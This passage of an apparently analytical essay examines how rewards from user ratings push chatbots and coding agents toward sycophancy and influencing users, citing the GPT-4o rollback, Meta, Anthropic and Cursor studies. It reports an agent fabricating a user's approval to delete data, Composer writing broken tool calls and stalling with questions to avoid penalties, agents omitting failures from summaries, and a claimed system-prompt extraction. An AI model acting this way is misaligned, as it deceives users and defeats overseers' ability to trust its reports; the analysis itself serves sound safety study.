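Conversations in therapy-talk and political-questions end after one response, so k is 0 and all the influence the policy learned there was immediate. A false booking confirmation is also rated immediately, but the user may still believe it when rating the second response. Part of the gain could therefore come from the later rating, and the experiment doesn't separate that part from the immediate gain.

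Action-advice is the only environment built around a later rating. The policy's first response affects whether the user goes ahead with the action. If they do, the simulation has them enjoy it and come back pleased, and they tend to rate the next response higher. Training scored the whole conversation, so a higher second rating also rewarded the first response. In the flattery formula, k and p are both 1. The first response's effect on the user meets the definition of lasting influence, although it lasts for only one turn and changes the user's mood and circumstances more than their standards.

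Williams and colleagues call the behavior in all four environments feedback gaming, and reserve the older term "feedback tampering" for deeper changes, such as new preferences or values. The distinction fits their experiments, which couldn't show a policy causing lasting changes in what its users want. Each simulated user is a model with fixed weights and a prompt, so the policy's influence persists only in the transcript, and the next conversation starts with a new user.

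Training on conversations of up to ten turns became unstable, and the resulting policies were not much more harmful than those trained on one or two turns. This is weak evidence about what a better training method would do, because the incentive may have been present while the optimizer was too weak to respond to it.

The larger uncertainty is whether real users would rate responses as the simulated users did. Small language models wrote the ratings, the booking tool always failed, and harmful choices in the action-advice setting always turned out well. Williams and colleagues ruled out a version with real users as too costly and ethically doubtful. They argue that the realism of the average user matters less because a small susceptible minority is enough for a model to learn manipulation. That argument holds if the model can easily recognize those users, but is much weaker otherwise.

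They also suspect that the experiments by Wen and colleagues, which used paid evaluators, understate what would happen with users, because a policy can't adapt to an evaluator it has no information about. Annotators who chat with the model directly, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did for HH-RLHF, are an exception.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

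OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. The reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had seemed useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward's check on sycophancy.

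OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process didn't include a test for it. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over its testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

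The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B test results were good.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because one of its measures, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had also become a training signal. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups would do well on that measure. In OpenAI's account, the testers were the only reviewers who were not also the users the replies were pleasing.

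Pooled thumbs data can explain the episode without any strategy aimed at returning users. In an invented example, the main reward scores a frank reply 0.3 higher than an agreeable one, while users' thumbs score the agreeable one 0.5 higher. With all the weight on the main reward, the frank reply leads. Shifting 40% of the weight to thumbs puts the agreeable reply ahead by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.02, though neither signal has changed. With a penalty weight of 0.1, this shift raises the odds that the optimal policy gives the agreeable reply from a twentieth of the starting model's odds to 1.2 times those odds, a 25-fold rise. Each reply earns credit only for its own rating, so k is 0.

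Lasting influence may still have played a part. OpenAI's A/B tests also look at usage patterns, which could reward a version for making people come back. But nothing in the published account requires that explanation, and the company released no figures that would separate the possible causes, some of which have little to do with ratings. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the update's system prompt, which told the model to "match the user's vibe". If that is right, some of the agreeableness came from an instruction rather than from training.

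### After the rollback

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Whether this helps depends on how the later feedback is used in training. Someone who followed bad advice may rate it more accurately a month later, so a delayed rating can be a useful check. But if users' satisfaction over months becomes a reward for the replies they received in that time, the credit window grows to cover those months. A reply that makes a person fonder of the chatbot, or more dependent on it, would then earn credit for every later rating it raised, so the change would introduce a reward for lasting influence while reducing the reward for immediate influence.

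User signals had been important to GPT-4o well before the April update. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, December 2025) attributes much of the model's popularity to training on head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. OpenAI staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using it because people liked the result, although some colleagues warned that overuse could make the model unsafe.

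As with annotators' comparisons, general goodwill gives a reply no advantage here, but a compliment that makes the reply more attractive than its rival does. OpenAI remained interested in such data after the rollback. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* quotes a later memo in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, asked for "better use of user signals".

### Hearts at Meta

OpenAI published no measurements of the effect of its thumbs signal. Meta's experiment with heart emojis partly fills that gap, because Han and colleagues changed only the weight on predicted hearts in training.

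The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with users returning. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, a heart rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. A higher rate of thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds. People who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and return, so these correlations don't show that hearted replies brought users back. Although retention influenced the choice of signal, each reply was rewarded only for its own predicted chance of getting a heart, not for bringing the user back.

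In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts. The baseline rate of 0.1% is about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, compared with 1,097 for the version with a small weight on hearts and 1,280 for the version with a large one. The first increase is uncertain, with a 95% interval from just under 1% to 19%. The interval for the second is 19% to 37%. Both intervals were calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one person may have sent many, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

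Alongside these gains, the score from the separate helpfulness reward fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the large one, and safety declined somewhat in both cases. The heart predictor sometimes penalized proper refusals, because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. It was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warm manner matters to people and nobody can easily check the answer.

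The most visible reward hacking was saying goodbye more often. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the large weight. The model trained with the large weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. If that ratio held in the live test, the extra goodbyes explain only about 2 percentage points of the 28% increase in hearts. Most of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone.

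The farewells are also what one would expect if training credited each reply only with its own rating. Ending a conversation early gives up any hearts that later replies might have won, so a policy credited for those hearts would have had a reason to keep people talking. Instead, both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues suggest optimizing for retention and trust in future, which would make more than the present rating count.

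The heart predictor was also good at forecasting how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. Across ten earlier versions, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts after release. The researchers propose using it to block releases that users would like less, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They warn that the predictor alone would mostly measure positive tone.

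### Learning from users' complaints

A thumbs-up doesn't show what the user liked. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, another Meta team (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tried to learn from what people write next. They studied WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of user messages, the user tried again with some kind of feedback, such as asking for more detail. Praise was much less specific than this feedback and appeared in only 1.25% of messages.

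Reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI) has two versions. In one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrites an unsatisfactory answer using the user's follow-up message, and training favors the rewrite over the original. In the other, the model being trained writes 64 answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training favors the best over the worst. Both versions use a persona, a short summary of the user's preferences inferred from their past conversations. In the second version, the reward model receives this persona.

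An OpenAI model acting as judge compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's original answers. The untrained Llama model won 31% of the comparisons when it had the persona, the version trained on rewrites won 55%, and the version trained on persona-based rewards won 53%. Ten outside participants, who had not written the prompts, also preferred the two trained versions to the original Llama in 73% and 74% of cases.

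Jin and colleagues report no reward hacking, but their setup could have missed some kinds. The judge inferred each user's preferences from past conversations, much as the training did, so an answer that overindulged those preferences could score well in both training and evaluation. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of instruction following, persona-based rewards produced a length-adjusted win rate of 77.9%, compared with 77.0% for generic rewards on the same prompts. Nearly all of the gain on this test therefore came from using the reward model, with little added by information about users.

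Users' follow-ups also needed heavy filtering, because they included harmful requests and feedback that contradicted the original question. Training on rewrites improved the judge's overall score by 23.4 points when reward models screened the data, but by only 2.5 points when they didn't. The reward models therefore determined which user feedback was used, and any bias they shared with people, such as a bias toward confident answers, could pass through the filter.

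The personas raise the question of targeting again, since they give the policy a description of each user, much like the memory in therapy-talk. The preferences found were mostly unremarkable. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious, professional tone and 4.9% a casual, humorous one, which is nearly the opposite of the bubbly manner that hearts encouraged at Meta. The products and their users differ, but so do the signals, since people may leave hearts mainly in warm conversations and ask for corrections mainly when they are working.

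RLHI gives a policy no incentive for lasting influence, because the conversations ended before training began. Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but trained on new replies written by Llama instead of ChatGPT's originals, so a user's complaint might concern a fault that the new reply didn't have. They expect major gains from a live version, in which a deployed model keeps learning from its own conversations, as the coding tool Cursor already does. What a user asks for next could then depend on what the policy's earlier replies led them to expect.

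### What Claude's users approved of

By 2026, at least one developer had studied its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for signs of this danger. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, looked for conversations with Claude that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. Severe cases of what the study calls disempowerment potential were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations.

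They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it doesn't arise only because users rate conversations about relationships more kindly than those about code.

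A smaller set of conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were still above average when users had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory Claude had endorsed. But they were well below average when users had sent a message Claude drafted, or acted on its judgment, and the conversation showed the results, often because users regretted what they had done. Users gave Claude lower ratings for harm they had noticed, and people who hold a false belief usually don't know it is false.

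These ratings don't show that people preferred the harmful replies to better ones, because nobody saw an alternative. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. Even so, Sharma and colleagues warn that training preference models on such feedback could create problematic incentives. Nie and colleagues were similarly cautious in Meta's 2026 work on social chatbots, giving user signals only a secondary role.

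The Anthropic study also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. The team had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 conversations and selected the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies. They then generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and let the reward model choose among them. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model therefore did not strongly favor such replies, as users' raw thumbs ratings might have suggested, but it would also give a policy little incentive to avoid them. The prompts were artificial and the model that classified the answers was inconsistent, so the study could have missed a small effect in either direction.

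## Long conversations and remembered users

When training treats a whole conversation as one episode, a reply can earn credit for the ratings of later replies. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for help with a grant application and rates each of its five replies. In the first, the chatbot tells her that most applicants need months and that even a rough draft would be an achievement. She finds this slightly discouraging and rates the reply 0.05 lower, but she now expects less, so she rates each of the next four 0.1 higher. The remark raises the conversation's total rating by 4 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.35, so training makes such remarks more common. In the flattery formula, p is 1 because the same person rates every turn, and k falls from 4 for the first reply to 0 for the last.

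Training on conversations doesn't always widen the credit window like this. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, contrast static-context training with interactive training. In static-context training, the policy writes the next reply in a logged conversation, and the developer scores only that reply. The earlier turns are fixed text, so k is 0 however long the conversation was. In interactive training, the policy writes every reply, a simulated user responds to each one, and the developer uses the reward for the whole conversation to train the policy on all its replies. Only interactive training can reward an early reply for its effect on later turns.

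### A person whose standards can change

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task by its possible states, the available actions, how each action changes the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and an action can change θ as well as the outside world. If the person rates every step as it happens, training maximizes

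R_θ₀(s₀, a₀) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁) + … + R_θ_H₋₁(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁)

where s is the state, a is the action and H is the horizon, the number of steps that count. In a conversation, each step can be one reply.

People's standards also change without any help from a chatbot, so Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one that does nothing, π₀. A policy influences a person if it makes the probabilities of different sequences of θ differ from what they would have been under π₀. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy π* that maximizes it has such an effect:

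P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π₀)

This definition includes side effects. If the best mathematics tutor also makes students fonder of mathematics, the objective creates an incentive for influence in this sense, even if that fondness is not rewarded. The definition also depends on what "doing nothing" means, which is hard to settle for a chatbot when somebody has just asked it a question.

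Their main example is about Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. Each turn, a system can show him one or leave him alone. He values being left alone at 10 and the first conspiracy theory at −100. But seeing it converts him, and he then values each further one at 100 for as long as the system keeps showing them.

| Turns counted | Total if the system keeps showing conspiracy theories | Total if it leaves Bob alone |
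|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

By the third turn, the system earns more in total if it converts Bob. In the flattery formula, c is 110 because the system earns −100 in the first turn instead of 10, and d is 90 because it earns 100 in each later turn instead of 10. It takes two later turns to make up the loss of 110.

The arithmetic doesn't show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in an example about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch when an AI trainer nudges her to exercise. She dislikes the first nudge, then feels energized and is glad of the later ones. Many people would approve of the trainer but object to the system that converted Bob, though training rewards both equally.

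### The theorem on long horizons

Carroll and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive for influence. Their theorem covers finite settings with two reward functions, where each action has a definite outcome and a person who has changed can't change back. Let r̄ be the average reward per step over an endless run. The condition is that, for some ε > 0,

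r̄(some policy, after the change) − max r̄(any policy that never causes the change) > ε

If this holds, every optimal policy causes the change once H is large enough. The proof is that a policy needs only a limited number of steps to bring about the change, so it loses only a limited amount of reward along the way. The advantage afterwards keeps growing with the number of steps and eventually exceeds any fixed loss. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he changes back if the system stops, but the same reasoning applies to him.

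The theorem doesn't specify how long is long enough. If influence loses 2 points on a five-point scale and adds 0.1 to every later rating, it raises the total only after more than 20 further replies. Few conversations last that long; the average in WildChat is 2.54 turns, according to Jin and colleagues. Training on single conversations therefore mainly rewards influence that loses few points or works quickly, as it did over two turns in the action-advice environment. Joining many conversations into one episode would also reward influence that works more slowly and loses more points.

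### When a longer horizon helps

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can show a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait gets higher ratings at first, but it disillusions the user, who then rates everything lower. A recommender rewarded only for the next rating shows clickbait, while one also rewarded for later ratings has an incentive to show news. YouTube explored longer time horizons partly for this reason.

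Conversations can work the same way. A user may be delighted by a confident reply that contains broken code, then run the code and come back annoyed. Training on single replies rewards the model for the user's initial delight alone, while training on the whole conversation also counts the lower ratings the reply causes later.

This protection is missing at the end of an episode. When the number of steps is fixed, the best policy in the clickbait example shows news until the last step and then switches to clickbait, because no later rating can lower its reward. The final reply of a conversation also has no later rating, so training can still reward it for a promise that the user won't discover is false until the next day.

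A longer horizon also lets a policy learn influence that takes several steps, and gives that influence time to increase the reward. A recommender with a longer horizon might therefore give up clickbait and encourage addictive habits instead. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence. A developer has to ask which kinds of influence are possible in a particular product, and how soon the resulting harm would appear in the ratings.

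### Which Bob gives the rating

The result also depends on whose standards the score uses. Here are three turns with Bob, scored in three ways:

| Who judges the three turns | Total if the system converts Bob | Total if it leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, after each turn | 100 | 30 |
| Bob at the end, looking back over all three | 300 | 30 |
| Bob by his original standards | −300 | 30 |

If Bob gives only one rating, at the end of the conversation, influencing him no longer lowers the reward at first, because once converted he approves even of the conspiracy theory he disliked at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this objective final reward and consider it the most open to influence of the eight they compare. Under it, converting Bob earns more reward than not converting him even in a one-turn conversation, 100 compared with 10.

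The one-turn case helps explain why Carroll and colleagues list standard RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) under both final reward and "myopic reward", which counts only the current step. The classification depends on what counts as a step. If each token is a step, the annotator judges many steps together after reading the whole response, in whatever frame of mind it has produced. The reward is then final, and the change in the annotator's judgement is immediate influence. If the whole response is one step, training counts the reward for that response and ignores the rest of the conversation. The reward is then myopic and gives no credit for lasting influence. Carroll and colleagues admit that the token version stretches the idea of changing preferences and assumes that annotators return to the same frame of mind before each new response.

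Scoring the system by Bob's original standards removes the reward for converting him. A developer can approximate this by keeping the reward model fixed throughout training, but if the developer collected Bob's preferences after his conversion, training would reward keeping him converted. Scoring by original standards can also reward changing someone. For example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system scored by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

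### Training with simulated users

Reinforcement learning needs far more conversations than a developer can easily arrange with people, so researchers often use simulated users. The reward may come from an outside judge, the simulated user, or a check on the finished work.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used outside judges to score an assistant's conversations with simulated users. Each simulated user had a goal, such as making a text more concise, and talked to the assistant for up to five exchanges, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations. Two judge models, which knew the goal, then rated the conversation from 0 to 10. Their average rating became the reward for the whole conversation, so an early reply could earn credit for its effect on later ones. Putting the simulated user in a good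 mood would raise the reward only if it also raised the judges' ratings, for instance because the user's thanks made the work look better.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user can also be the rater. Before writing each message, it privately assesses the assistant's last reply and rates it from 1 to 5. Training maximizes the average rating over three turns, so k is 2 for the first reply and p is 1. This is the case where Bob rates every turn, with a model in Bob's place. A small assistant trained this way met 41.4% of the requirements on a set of realistic tasks, up from 28.8% before training. When trained with a separate judge, it met 41.1%, but the training took more than twice as much computation.

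The simulated ratings deliberately cover only what a user could notice, such as a missing section or the wrong format, and not facts the user couldn't realistically check. This makes them more lifelike, but training then rewards an answer that looks correct as much as one that is correct. The ratings were also imprecise, with a correlation of only 0.38, averaged over a conversation, with real people's ratings in a separate dataset.

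The main tests in these two studies measured usefulness, not manipulation. Naous and colleagues checked individual replies against lists of task requirements, a method that wouldn't show whether an assistant had learned to lower a user's expectations early in a conversation. Suh and colleagues also asked people which assistant they preferred, but people could prefer an assistant because it flattered them.

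Wang and colleagues rewarded only the finished work, which meant a correct final answer in mathematics and a close match to a target text in document editing. Training with an ordinary prompted user simulator raised accuracy in mathematics from 82.3% to 89.3% but lowered the editing score from 32.2 to 26.1. Training with a simulator fine-tuned on better conversations raised both scores, to 91.5% and 34.6. They attribute the difference to ordinary simulated users being too agreeable. These users accept wrong answers or reveal the right ones, and the policy learns to exploit this.

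Part of that explanation fits the reward poorly. The score depended only on the finished work, so the simulated user's approval couldn't raise it by itself. A leaked answer could, so the reward encouraged coaxing the user into revealing one, even though the user isn't a rater. Outcome rewards therefore remove the incentive to please the user but can leave other reasons to influence them.

Whole-conversation training strengthens whatever the reward favors, so it can also be used against deception, with a reward that penalizes it. Naous and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Abdulhai and colleagues in which a judge model scored every turn, with the aim of making the assistant less deceptive.

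Sycophancy in long conversations remains common. *FIGS* (2026) tested three current models, each with three different simulated users. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was sycophantic in 38–42% of scenarios, GLM 5.3 in 57–64% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 67–72%. The choice of simulated user made little difference. These figures come from finished models, so they don't show whether whole-conversation training contributed to the sycophancy.

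### Simulated users who start afresh

Each episode starts with a new simulated user, so training can't reward a reply for its effect on what a user believes a week later. But if lowering expectations in the first reply raises the next two ratings across thousands of simulated conversations, the policy will learn this tactic and use it with real users, who may still expect less a week later.

Whether such a tactic works on people depends partly on how realistic the simulated users were. In the study by Suh and colleagues, 283 people compared assistants that had trained with different simulators. An assistant trained with a model that was only told to act like a user did no better than the untrained original, winning 50.6% of comparisons. One trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%. What the second assistant learned carried over to people, and ways of influencing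 users might too. A more realistic simulator could therefore make an assistant both more useful and better at influencing people, though the study didn't test this.

Other tactics work only on the simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an agent that kept scoring well with the simulated user it had trained with but did worse when GPT-4.1 played the user. The training simulator gave nearly the same responses each time. Training with a more varied simulator lowered training scores but improved results with GPT-4.1. However, as with a large pool of raters, variety doesn't remove tricks that work on almost everyone.

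Mistakes in the simulation can also accumulate over a conversation. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between a policy's simulated and real scores. If the simulator is wrong by the same amount at every turn, that limit is 15 times as high for five turns as for one, because an early error affects every later turn.

*PRISM-X* (2026) found that sycophancy develops differently with real and simulated users. In conversations with people, the models were more sycophantic than the users, and each side's sycophancy encouraged the other's. Simulated users became highly sycophantic as soon as they had a reply to agree with, and the models responded by becoming less so. A policy could therefore behave well with simulated users and still develop a pattern of mutual flattery with real ones.

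A policy can also have a lasting influence on users without being rewarded for it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who starts undecided between two hypotheses and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability, but doesn't know that the chatbot is sycophantic. In simulated conversations of 100 rounds, more sycophantic chatbots led more users into extreme false beliefs. The user's opinion shaped what they wrote, and the chatbot's agreement then strengthened that opinion. A policy that has learned to agree for the sake of the current rating could have the same effect, even with k at 0.

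### Memory across sessions

A chatbot with memory keeps information about a user from one conversation to the next, and its earlier replies may have changed the user by the time they return. This makes lasting influence possible, but training rewards it only if ratings from later conversations count toward the reward for earlier replies.

Suppose flattery in a reply lowers that reply's rating by 0.5 and raises every later rating by 0.1, and a user has four conversations of five replies each. If each conversation is a separate episode, flattery in the first reply adds at most 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 to later ratings in the episode, which is less than the 0.5 lost. If all four conversations form one episode, it adds 19 × 0.1 = 1.9. The chatbot's memory can be the same in both cases.

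Training can include memory without this credit. Jin and colleagues, for example, use personas that summarize users' past conversations. Their training compares two replies to the same message, with the same persona attached to both, and adjusts the policy only for those replies. A policy can still use memory to tailor its flattery, which may be why OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

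A persona can also carry the effects of earlier influence into later rewards. If a chatbot persuades a woman to stop asking for sources, her next summary may record that she prefers answers without them, and a reward model that uses the summary will then score such answers higher. The reply that persuaded her gets no credit for those later rewards, so the incentive is hidden. Updating the summary more often doesn't solve the problem because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a user who has changed may tell the system that he wants to stay that way.

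A developer can reveal the incentive without training on long episodes. Suppose a reward model reads one reply and predicts whether the user will still be active in a month. Training scores each reply separately, but the prediction reflects everything that usually happens during that month, including how later replies benefit from changes the first one caused. In 2016, YouTube's recommender similarly chose videos by their predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly deploying such a system, measuring the long-term result and retraining the predictor is equivalent to reinforcement learning over the whole period, if the predictions are accurate enough. Predictions are noisy and users change for other reasons, so a real system might fall well short of the optimum. Still, the length of the credit window depends on both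 the episode length and the longest-term outcome in the reward.

The policy's incentives also depend on how the developer combines ratings. Suppose two users rate every reply 0.6, but one rates 20 replies and the other leaves after five. Their ratings add up to 12 and 3, but both average 0.6. Averaging each user's ratings therefore doesn't penalize the policy when a dissatisfied user leaves before giving a low rating. Adding them up rewards the policy for keeping users coming back, whether by helping them or by making them dependent on it.

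## Agents that work for the people who judge them

An agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as searching files, running programs and editing documents. Someone who rates a reply in a chat has usually read the earlier replies, but an agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone judges the result, and the user often reads only the final summary.

Suppose a user asks an agent to merge two customer lists overnight. The agent leaves out 40 records it can't match. In the morning it reports that it merged 2,310 records and that the new file opens correctly. Both statements are true, and she gives it a thumbs-up. The agent raised its rating by choosing what to report, and training then credits every step of the run, including the one that dropped the records. As in other cases where a rater sees only part of the work, she can't judge what she doesn't see,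 but here the agent also writes most of what she does see.

An agent also chooses when to ask questions. If it had messaged her at midnight to ask whether to skip unmatched entries, she might have agreed without knowing what they were, and then felt partly to blame for the missing customers. A different question might have saved the records, but her rating wouldn't show which kind she had answered.

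Whether training favors hiding a failure depends on how often users discover it before they give feedback. In an invented example, a user gives 0.4 to an agent that admits a failure, 0.9 to one that hides it successfully, and 0.1 to one that the user catches. If the user catches a share q of hidden failures, hiding pays when

0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q > 0.4

which means that q is below 62.5%.

Finished models differ widely in how much bad news they leave out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test that gave the model a record of flawed coding work and an open request to summarize it. The flaw might be a failing test, a missing feature or an unapproved design decision. Opus 4.8 failed to mention the important problem in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, released about seven weeks earlier. The records were shorter than many of those where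 such omissions occur in real use, and the model hadn't done the work itself, so it could omit problems at a different rate when summarizing its own long jobs.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor makes a programming tool with a coding agent called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company trains Composer on its users' reactions. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, which reproduce a programmer's computer well but not the programmer's behavior. Cursor instead records what real programmers do in the editor after Composer acts, and turns those reactions into rewards.

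Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from people using the current version. The team converts them into rewards, updates the model's weights, and runs a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become much worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

Updating this quickly keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so, because users are reacting to the same version that the update will change. Jackson and colleagues say that even on-policy data gives a noisy signal and needs large batches, and that older data would make over-optimization more likely. But quick updates also remove the protection of a dataset collected in advance, because each new version learns from judgments that the version from a few hours earlier had a chance to influence.

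In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The company gives no baselines or margins of error. If the changes are relative and users previously complained after 10% of replies, they would now complain after about 9.7%. This gain is small but worthwhile if the company can repeat it often.

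Programmers return to their tools every day, so a tool could have a lasting influence on them. But as long as the reward for an edit comes only from the user's reaction to that edit, the incentive to influence users over time stays hidden.

### Two ways to avoid a bad rating

Cursor found two kinds of reward hacking. One involved tool calls, the formatted instructions that Composer writes to read a file or run a command. The team had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by writing an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task.

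Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the agent has a 30% chance of success. A real attempt is then worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call is worth 0. The broken call is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Training makes failed attempts less likely but does not penalize broken calls, so over time the agent makes broken calls on a larger share of difficult tasks. The team fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

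In the other, subtler failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never began to favor editing again, and without a fix the rate of editing would have kept falling steeply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate.

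The broken calls affected only the record of the user's reaction. A programmer whose agent broke down halfway through a task was probably annoyed, but the pipeline discarded the evidence, so the programmer's judgment never became reward.

The clarifying questions did reach the user and may have had some influence. A person who answers a question may feel consulted, or blame their own answer when the code turns out badly. But the advantage that Jackson and colleagues describe doesn't depend on this influence, because it came from leaving the user no edit to reject. The booking agent that talked people out of seeing a ballet is a clearer case of influence, because its users had to change their minds. Keeping complete records is a good remedy for Cursor's two failures, but it wouldn't help with an agent whose users are pleased with bad work.

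Avoiding risky edits can also distort the measures a company uses to judge its agent. If an agent makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep half, users keep 82% of its edits overall. If it asks questions instead of making the risky edits, they keep 90%, although the agent is no better at programming and does less of it. Cursor's A/B figures may not reflect this effect, since the team corrected the reward, but the share of edits kept is hard to interpret without the number of edits made.

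An agent can also invent a user's judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an agent in internal use that needed the user's explicit approval before deleting something, and made up a quotation in which the user gave it. Anthropic found agents working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a developer trained on approvals recorded this way, a model could be rewarded based on a judgment that nobody had made.

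### Whether real users are harder to fool

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from live use, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

Users are good judges of faults they notice quickly. Somebody whose program no longer starts will complain even if it passes every test, and millions of users bring problems that no benchmark designer thought of. But Composer's users currently give feedback within about an hour of an edit. In that time they may catch well over 62.5% of crashes, but far fewer security holes or rounding errors in a report that runs once a year. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, students accepted nearly half of the wrong programs that the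 model wrote after training. Cursor's users know their own projects much better than those students knew the test problems, and they have more to lose, so they probably do better, though nobody has published how much better.

An agent can also sway users by pleasing them, which it can't do to a test suite. A cheerful summary may stop a tired programmer from looking closely at the work, but it doesn't change whether a test passes. So although people are a better check than a benchmark on obviously broken work, they are a worse one on work that merely sounds good.

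The company's two examples give the argument little support. Staff found the decline in editing by monitoring, not by hearing from users, because the agent had learned to avoid giving users anything to reject. In the other case, users may well have complained, but the pipeline discarded their complaints along with the broken calls. Jackson and colleagues do make their argument conditional on the reward truly capturing what users want. If it does, a higher reward means a better model by definition, but in both failures the reward didn't capture this. The contrast with simulation is also overstated, since a developer can hold back some tests to catch a model that has learned to cheat on the others. Cursor itself runs a benchmark before each release.

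### Feedback on finished work

Cursor expects its agents to work on longer tasks in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be less frequent but, in the company's view, "crisper", because the user will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit.

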